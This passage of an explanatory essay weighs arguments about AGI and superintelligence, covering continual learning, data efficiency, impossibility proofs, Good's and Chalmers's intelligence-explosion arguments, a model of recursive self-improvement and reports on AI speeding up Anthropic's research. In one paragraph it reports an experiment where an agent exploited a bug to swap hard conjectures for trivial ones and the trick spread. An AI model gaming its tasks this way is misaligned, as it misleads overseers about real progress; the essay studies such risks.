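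Marcus's argument now depends largely on the difference between checkable and uncheckable work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) attributes much of the success to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built by people over many years. Medicine and business have no comparable resource. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results that October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might not generalize beyond fields where work can be checked. OpenAI had published too little about its methods for anyone to tell which.

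This claim is narrower than his original one and easier to test, and some evidence already counts against it. No computer can mark the professional work in GDPval-AA as right or wrong, yet the ratings rose a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. But those ratings don't show how often the work contains a serious mistake. Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks for AI, several of which have no automatic check. As of September 2026, Marcus wasn't aware of any AI that had managed one.

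### Goals and experience

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He disagreed with the many people who cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models. The essay argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

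Sutton thinks an intelligent system needs a goal, because without one it can't tell whether an action was good. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. If he is right, a system without goals or experience will struggle to surpass its human examples and won't be able to adapt when those examples are wrong.

This describes a base model well. But reinforcement learning gives a model a goal, such as a working program, and lets it learn from success and failure. After the interview, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model that has learned from human text succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue support his argument, since reinforcement learning produced new abilities only by building on skills the model had encountered in pretraining.

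The history of Go supports both of them. Human games were a useful start for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which learned from them before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from its own games and beat that version 100 games to none. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, so learning it from scratch is much easier than learning to run a business that way.

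Current training therefore gives language models goals and experience, mostly on tasks that developers choose and a computer can check. Sutton's criticism applies more clearly after training, because a model's weights normally stop changing once its developers release it, whereas a squirrel keeps learning from what it does throughout its life.

### Learning after deployment

Patel considers this the main obstacle to AGI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves after the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first attempt.

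Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same criticism on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He said models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment without a new training run. He expected this and other problems with AI agents to take about a decade to solve. Bostrom's remark that current AI is always on its first day at the job also describes this weakness.

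If the argument is right, a system will do well on tasks that a newcomer can complete from written instructions, and badly on work that takes months of practice with a particular team. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories fits this prediction, as does Forrester's observation that what Astra learns disappears when the session ends.

Harnesses provide a partial substitute. A system can save notes and read them again later, and many models can take in a million tokens at once. But if a person reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day at work, or about 40,000 tokens, a million tokens would cover only 25 working days. It is also easier to write notes about facts, such as a client's preference for short reports, than about skills, such as an experienced editor's sense of what to cut.

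The obvious alternative is to update the weights as the system works. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many different things, so training it on something new can damage what it already knew. Researchers have made some progress on this since 2025:

- *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write its own study notes about a passage and then update its weights on them. It later answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages without seeing them, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. But it forgot earlier passages as the updates accumulated.
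- *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) updated only the small part of a model's memory most relevant to each new fact. After the model had learned the new facts, its score on a set of older questions fell by 11 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning caused a fall of 89 per cent.
- *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) let a model that could see a demonstration teach a copy of itself that couldn't. A single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

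These experiments show that changing a model's weights doesn't have to make it forget. But the models' tasks were still far from a new employee's, because the researchers chose what the models should learn and tested them on a few facts or skills. An employee also has to notice which of the day's events are worth learning from.

Commercial products have begun to learn from use in a limited way. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company said that it trains this model on whether users accept its suggestions, and that it releases improved versions several times a day. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. But everyone gets the same version, so the model learns what programmers in general want, not how one company's software works.

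A system that learned a particular job would need separate changes for each customer, which would cost more than sharing one set of weights. The model in use would also no longer be the one its maker tested for safety. Neither problem makes continual learning impossible, and research on it so far uses fairly ordinary training methods, so the current approach might eventually produce it.

### How much data people need

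A related argument is that language models need far more data than people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

LeCun makes the same point with teenagers, who learn to drive from far less driving data than the billions of hours car companies have. Someone fairly replied that the teenager really had 17 years of training, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours. A billion hours is 10,000 times as much.

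Other replies narrow the gap more. Children learn from everything they see and touch as well as from words. Evolution has also prepared their brains to learn, though the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to store anything like the weights of a large model. The results being compared are also unequal, because a language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, while a 13-year-old doesn't learn all of that.

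Models also learn much more efficiently once they are trained, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Pretraining may therefore be a very expensive way to produce an efficient learner, which matters less because the developer pays for it only once. But Astra needed the rules it learned only for a short game, whereas a person who learns to drive keeps the skill for decades.

Researchers can also reduce the amount of data that pretraining itself needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues assumed that text was scarce but computation was plentiful. By combining several models and preventing them from fitting their training data too closely, they got the same performance from about a fifth of the data. They used small models and only 200 million tokens, so the gain might not carry over to large models. It would take about seven compounding fivefold improvements to close a 100,000-fold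 gap.

Most definitions of AGI don't require a system to learn from as little data as people do, but this ability matters where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or a company's unusual way of working. Genewein and colleagues suggest that practice in simulations might ease the general shortage of data, but nobody has a good simulation of most workplaces.

### Proofs of impossibility

Some critics go further and claim to have mathematical proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. They used a method called diagonalisation, which starts by numbering all possible models and all possible questions. They then defined a world in which the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at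 least one question wrong in that world.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the truth can be anything a computer program could generate, and it counts a single wrong answer as failure. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong or whether anyone would ask the questions it gets wrong. It also applies to every computer program, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Since people are generally intelligent despite their mistakes, the theorem can't rule out AGI. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) proved that enough good training data can make the probability of such errors negligible, even though some errors remain possible.

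*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is more informative about real systems. Some facts, such as an unknown person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result assumes the model always answers. A system that says "I don't know" can avoid these errors, but most benchmarks give no credit for that response, so developers have a reason to train models to guess.

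Ephektikoi (2026), an opinion piece in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence* that uses both papers, makes a better argument than the proofs alone provide. It argues that falling error rates are reassuring only if they can fall to the level of a good professional, and that people can notice their mistakes and change how they work. Neither paper proves that models must stay above a professional's error rate. The point about changing how one works is correct for present systems, but it is another version of the argument about continual learning.

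Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made the most ambitious of these claims in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method. She must find a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. They proved that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time if a widely believed assumption in computer science is true. As the situations become more complex, the time required soon exceeds what any realistic computer could provide.

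In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the proof assumes, without justification, that the data can follow almost any pattern, including patterns as hard to learn as a secret code. A machine-learning system would have to learn only human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and account for how each method learns some patterns more easily than others.

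Blum and Rivest proved around 1990 that training even a three-unit neural network is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now train networks with billions of units. Van Rooij and colleagues also set a very low target. By the scaling formula, Chinchilla gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14 per cent, thousands of times better than a random guess from its vocabulary. This suggests that human language isn't one of the cases that make learning intractable, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem.

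### Which arguments survive

| Argument | Status | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors make long tasks impossible | Refuted | Nothing likely, since systems have already completed such tasks |
| Models can't answer every question correctly, so they can't be AGI | Refuted | A proof that their error rate must stay above a skilled person's |
| Learning human-like cognition is intractable | Refuted as a proof about real systems | A version that covers actual human behaviour |
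| Language models have no adequate model of the world | Weakened | New models failing when a familiar setting changes slightly |
| They can't acquire new skills efficiently | Weakened | Failure on open-ended tasks that people learn quickly |
| They generalise badly beyond their training data | Weakened | Progress stopping outside checkable fields |
| They have no goals and don't learn from experience | Weakened | Reinforcement learning failing on goals that take months to reach |
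| They have no continual learning | Standing | A system that keeps getting better at one job for months |
| They need far more data than people | Standing | A model that matches others with a tiny fraction of their text |

How much the two remaining arguments matter depends on the definition of AGI. A system without continual learning can't be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it might match the median human on most cognitive tasks and so meet Genewein and colleagues' definition. The arguments are also connected, because a job provides only a little data each day. A system that could update its weights safely but needed thousands of examples to learn anything would still learn too slowly.

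An employer could test whether a system learns on the job without seeing inside the model. The employer would compare a system that has spent three months in an office with a new copy that has the same written notes. If the experienced system does clearly better on the next month's work, it has learned something that notes can't replace. If the two do equally well, either the experienced system hasn't learned on the job or the notes were good enough for that kind of work. Comparing both with a person who had spent the same three months there would help to show which.

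## Testing the step from AGI to superintelligence

An AI that learned on the job as well as people do would remove one of the main obstacles to AGI. It might then stay near human level for decades, or it might help build successors that soon far surpassed people. Alexandr Wang expects the second outcome and, according to Common Dreams, warns that people may lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

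### The arguments of Good and Chalmers

This idea is decades older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument for it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
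4. If so, there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. (This premise carries the weight.)

The fourth step, which Good thought was beyond question, could fail because a machine that can design a better one may manage only a slight improvement or take a very long time. The explosion may not follow if good ideas become harder to find or the process hits a bottleneck, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good also starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone, so he doesn't explain how an AGI at the level of an ordinary person would come to do so.

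The philosopher David Chalmers added the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In simplified form, his argument is:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. (This premise carries the weight.)
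4. There will therefore be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument allows for a slow transition. He also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, because a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could prevent the next step.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Engineers can usually improve a program or train it for longer, whereas parents can't have a more intelligent child by trying harder. The third premise depends on a much stronger assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

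Suppose an AI designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent on some suitable scale. If every successor achieves the same percentage gain, the 50th will be about 117 times as intelligent as the original AI. If each percentage gain is half the previous one, the improvements never stop, but no successor will be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

### Thorstad's objections

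In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticises the claim that self-improving systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and others haven't provided it.

Chalmers pointed out that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while most people design nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this supports at most the first few rounds of improvement, and gives no reason to think that the hundredth round will be as productive as the first.

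He also argues that ideas become harder to find. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip on schedule, the industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that digital researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many of them in about 15 months, whereas the chip industry took four decades to achieve the same increase. Without the part of that growth that comes from higher spending, it would take about two years. This is a good reply about the supply of thinking, but it doesn't show how those researchers could run the extra experiments they would want.

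Another objection is that intelligence grows slowly compared with the resources put into it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But the shape of that growth depends partly on the rating scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale used for intelligence.

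Thorstad's last objection is that computers have physical limits, such as the energy they need and how small their parts can be. These limits do mean that growth of this kind can't last forever. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nothing in physics suggests that it is close to the best possible design.

Thorstad makes a good case that nobody can show by argument alone that a long, accelerating intelligence explosion will happen. But superintelligence may not require one. A brief acceleration might be enough, and steady growth could also get there, but later.

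### Four routes and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once:

| Route | What could stop it | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, larger models and more data | Money, electricity, chips or good data run short | Revenue from AI, more efficient methods, data from simulations |
| New methods | Research gets harder and nobody finds a better method | AI systems that help with the search |
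| Large collectives of AGIs | Copies repeat each other's mistakes and coordinate badly | Specialisation and better ways of organising agents |
| Recursive self-improvement | Developers can't test superhuman work well enough, or experiments stay slow | AI systems that write tests and choose better experiments |

More compute lets a system search through more possible answers or plans, but no computer could examine every possible chess game, and the best chess programs win by skipping unpromising moves. Reasoning models also need to search selectively, and their performance soon levels off when they are only given more time per problem. Larger computers also have engineering limits, because thousands of chips working together can spend more time moving data than calculating.

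Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests a deeper limit, which he calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models may likewise master human concepts without inventing new ones. However, no individual in 1650 could have reached relativity either. That took many generations of people with better and better instruments, so the example is better evidence that discovery needs experiments than that models can't form concepts.

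New methods are the hardest route to forecast. Genewein and colleagues mention training by reinforcement from the start and hardware that works more like a brain, but they say such changes are nearly impossible to predict.

Groups of agents can fail in ways that individuals can't. In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Several agents spontaneously objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. A larger group would have found the bug sooner, but exploiting the bug wouldn't have helped it prove more theorems.

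The same weakness could undermine recursive self-improvement. Self-play worked in Go because every game has a clear winner. General intelligence has no equally clear measure, and people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. If an AI optimises its successors for a flawed test, they may get better only at passing that test.

All four routes also depend on people allowing them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Competition among companies and among countries creates pressure to go ahead.

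### Would a million copies be enough?

Digital minds have several advantages over human ones that have nothing to do with being more intelligent:

- **Copying.** An operator can duplicate an AI together with everything it has learned, while every human expert has to start as a baby.
- **Speed.** Faster chips let an AI think faster. At 100 times human speed, it could fit a century of study into a year.
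- **Shared experience.** If copies have the same design, what one learns can go directly into the others' weights.
- **Memory and communication.** An AI can read several books in seconds. A digital chief executive could talk to every employee and wouldn't need layers of managers.
- **Moving and pausing.** An AI can transfer to a better computer, or stop for a year and continue without having forgotten anything.

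These advantages grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI copies laboratories can run might grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 copies of an AGI could run a million about two years later.

Their standard for superintelligence requires outdoing perhaps 200,000 years of expert work in about a year. A million copies working at human speed would do a million years of work in one year, five times as much, so they would easily have enough time.

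It is less clear whether they would have enough ability. Suppose each of a million copies has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the key idea for a new drug. If their attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly find it. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots, and if they all fail for the same reason, a million attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Someone also has to recognise the right idea among a million candidates. In mathematics a proof checker can do this in minutes, while in medicine it may take years of trials.

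Human organisations get much of their strength from specialists with different skills. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents mostly gain from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. An AGI with continual learning could gain more from specialisation, because one copy could study chemistry and another law, and the company could then copy each of them thousands of times. Their expertise would still be limited to what a median mind can reach with unlimited time and patience, which may be high in accounting and low in theoretical physics.

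A million copies of a mind that is median at everything would therefore probably fall short of the threshold, because the threshold covers virtually all fields and some of them depend on rare talent. The copies could still be superhuman at work that divides into many small, checkable parts, such as finding bugs in all the world's software. But a real AGI is unlikely to be median at everything. A million systems that were already superhuman at mathematics and programming, and about average at everything else, would be much more likely to qualify as superintelligent. They could also work on improving themselves.

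### A simple model of self-improvement

Two effects compete when AI systems do AI research. Better systems make research faster, but each improvement may leave harder problems for the next. Let $g$ stand for the gain in research speed from each doubling of AI capability, and $d$ for the growing difficulty of new ideas. Each doubling then multiplies the rate of progress by

$$2^{\,g-d}$$

For example, if $g = 0.5$, a doubling of capability makes research 41 per cent faster. If $d = 0.3$, the next doubling takes 23 per cent more work. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If $g - d$ is $-0.3$ instead, each doubling takes 23 per cent more time than the last. The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if the first one takes a year:

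| $g-d$ | Time for each doubling | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% less than the last | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | Always one year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.3 | 23% more than the last | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold increase. With $g - d = 0.2$, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That is impossible, so some limit would have to slow the process before then. With $g - d = -0.3$, progress never stops, but after the first few doublings it becomes too slow to be called an explosion. A modest difference in $g$ or $d$ can therefore change the time needed for ten doublings from about six years to about thirty.

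Estimates of $d$ vary by field. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold in four decades, each doubling needed about 15 per cent more research effort, so $d$ was about 0.2. For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency then needs twice the effort, so $d$ is 1, a much higher threshold for $g$ than the 0.2 for chips.

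**Slow experiments.** AI researchers have to train models to see which ideas work. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, with eight spent thinking and programming and four spent waiting for experiments. Better AI cuts the thinking and programming time by 13 per cent with each doubling, but the experiments always take four months. The eleventh doubling then takes six months and the twenty-first takes four and a half. Progress gets faster, but it can never be more than three times as fast as at the start.

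If the experiments also have to be 10 per cent longer for each doubling, progress speeds up only slightly. The fastest doubling takes a little over ten months, and by the eleventh the pace is slower than at the start. In the model, $g$ shrinks as waiting takes up more of the time, until it is smaller than $d$.

Without new chips, a laboratory can still run more digital researchers and more experiments each year as its software becomes more efficient, but the researchers and experiments compete for the same hardware. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so there may be little to spare for digital researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

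Some algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If $T$ is fixed, better algorithms help only until $A$ equals $T$, and after that capability stays the same however good they become. They cite a study in which improvements in pretraining methods were worth 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. This may be a fact about algorithms. It may also be that researchers with ever larger computers never tried to find methods for small ones.

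In reality the supply of chips is growing, as is the number of human researchers. Suppose these outside inputs double $s$ times a year and progress is proportional to them. As long as $g$ is smaller than $d$, the pace settles at

$$n = \frac{s}{d-g}$$

doublings of capability a year. Without help from AI, $g$ is zero and the pace is $s/d$. If $g$ rises to half of $d$, the pace doubles and then stays there. AI can therefore make AI research twice as fast without starting an explosion. Only when $g$ reaches $d$ can progress sustain itself with no growth in chips or staff.

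### Has the loop begun?

AI systems already do a large part of the work at some laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI is not used. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude had reached level 4, which Anthropic describes as leading the work, on 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

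Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure AI's share of research work and that AI systems are judging work by AI. The index also does not measure how fast the work gets done. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35 per cent faster. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

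Speed is better evidence that the loop is working. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace by then. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for the smaller Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 times.

On 5 November METR published a higher estimate, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October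 2025, but it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The difference from Anthropic's figure comes from models that the company hasn't released. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. This is a reason to be cautious about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily since 2024 but includes only models that outsiders can test.

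METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Someone who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment.

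The estimate has other weaknesses. Anthropic's index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Outsiders also can't check much of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

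Even so, the report is the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research. METR doesn't take money for such work, and its conclusion was partly unflattering to Anthropic. It found that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A faster pace doesn't show that progress can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how far away self-sustaining progress is, measuring AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under their assumptions about algorithms and compute, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at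 least 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent multiply productivity by about four. In the simple model, $g$ is about 0.6 and $d$ is 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about a third longer than the last if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing. If they kept growing, the pace would settle at about two and a half times what it would be without AI. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is consistent with a loop of this strength, though its index also reflects gains from training compute.

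Both the 15 per cent threshold and the 9 per cent return are rough estimates. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. But the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, the return on each of those would have been about 15 per cent, roughly equal to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

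Evidence from research is mixed. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than Anthropic's human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Models also outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they often fail at complex debugging. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that is rapidly getting stronger on such tasks.

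Open-ended research seems to be the weakest point. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But the outcome fits METR's conclusion, as McCandlish summarizes it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

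METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. It isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, other researchers can't tell whether METR overlooked something.

### Self-improvement without AGI

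The simple model doesn't require an AGI. The outcome depends on whether $g$ exceeds $d$, and a system could make AI research much faster without being able to cook, comfort a patient or remember last month's conversations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It defines a reproduction number, like the one for infectious diseases, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. It can pass 1 at any level of capability, and it can do so before anyone notices an acceleration.

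AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. In May 2026, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic's own research has since sped up in this way.

Such an acceleration might remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, so AI could become superhuman at speeding up programs and accelerate its own development. It might improve much less at medicine, management and other work where feedback is slow or unclear. AI systems could then make a series of breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while still falling short of AGI.

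The acceleration might also be temporary. If a laboratory's software already uses chips at 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can at most double that efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts of AI development that AI improves less. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

But a narrow system might discover something that makes its successors broad. Their example is an algorithm that learns from little data and updates a model's weights during use, which would address both remaining arguments against language models. In that case AI would automate AI research first, AGI would follow, and superintelligence might come soon afterwards because research would already be moving so fast. If nobody finds such an algorithm, AI could be extraordinarily good at AI research and still not be superintelligent, since superintelligence requires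 breadth.

The automation of AI research is therefore a better guide to how soon superintelligence might arrive than the date on which a system first qualifies as AGI. Companies could also measure it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute going to AI programming grew 100-fold in six months. It has not disclosed the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or, much more significantly, from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

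## Making separate forecasts for AGI and superintelligence

The estimates of $g$ and $d$ are too rough to produce a date for superintelligence, so forecasters also rely on judgment. Their forecasts can be compared only if they describe the same event. One person's forecasts for AGI and superintelligence must also be consistent with each other.

### How the two forecasts constrain each other

A system far better than people in nearly every cognitive domain also reaches human level in most of them. Superintelligence by a given date therefore can't be more probable than AGI by that date. This holds even if a narrow system improves itself until it is superintelligent without first being an AGI, because the resulting system would also count as an AGI and both would arrive on the same day.

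Let $G$ mean that AGI exists by the date, and $S$ that superintelligence does. Then

$$P(S) = P(G) \times P(S \mid G)$$

where $P(S \mid G)$ is the chance of superintelligence by the date if AGI exists by then. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60 per cent chance, and superintelligence by 2035 a 50 per cent chance if AGI comes in time. The chance of superintelligence by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The 50 per cent isn't the chance that AGI ever leads to superintelligence, which could be much higher. An AGI that arrives in December 2034 leaves hardly any time for the next step.

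Someone who gives superintelligence a 40 per cent chance and AGI 30 per cent has either made a mistake or used definitions under which a superintelligence need not be an AGI. They might, for example, require an AGI to cook and drive, but count a system as superintelligent if it is better than everyone at intellectual work. Both numbers could then be reasonable, but superintelligence wouldn't be a more advanced level of AGI.

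Now suppose the forecaster raises the standard for AGI from the median human to a skilled professional, which lowers its chance to 40 per cent. The chance of superintelligence stays at 30 per cent, because redefining AGI doesn't make superintelligence less likely. The chance of superintelligence given AGI therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent, since a system that meets the stricter definition is already closer to superintelligence. If the forecaster kept the conditional chance at 50 per cent, the chance of superintelligence would wrongly fall to 20 per cent.

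| Definition of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance of superintelligence if AGI comes | Chance of superintelligence by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled professional | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Median human | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Something today's systems already meet | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The 60 per cent covers every method of building AGI. Suppose the forecaster thinks language models, developed with the present recipe, have a 50 per cent chance of getting there by 2035, and that if they fail, some other method has a 20 per cent chance. The total is

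$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

If the forecaster became certain that language models would fail, the chance of AGI would fall only to 20 per cent. Ten points of the 60 per cent come from other methods, so it would be wrong to quote the whole figure as the chance that language models lead to AGI.

### The latest forecasts

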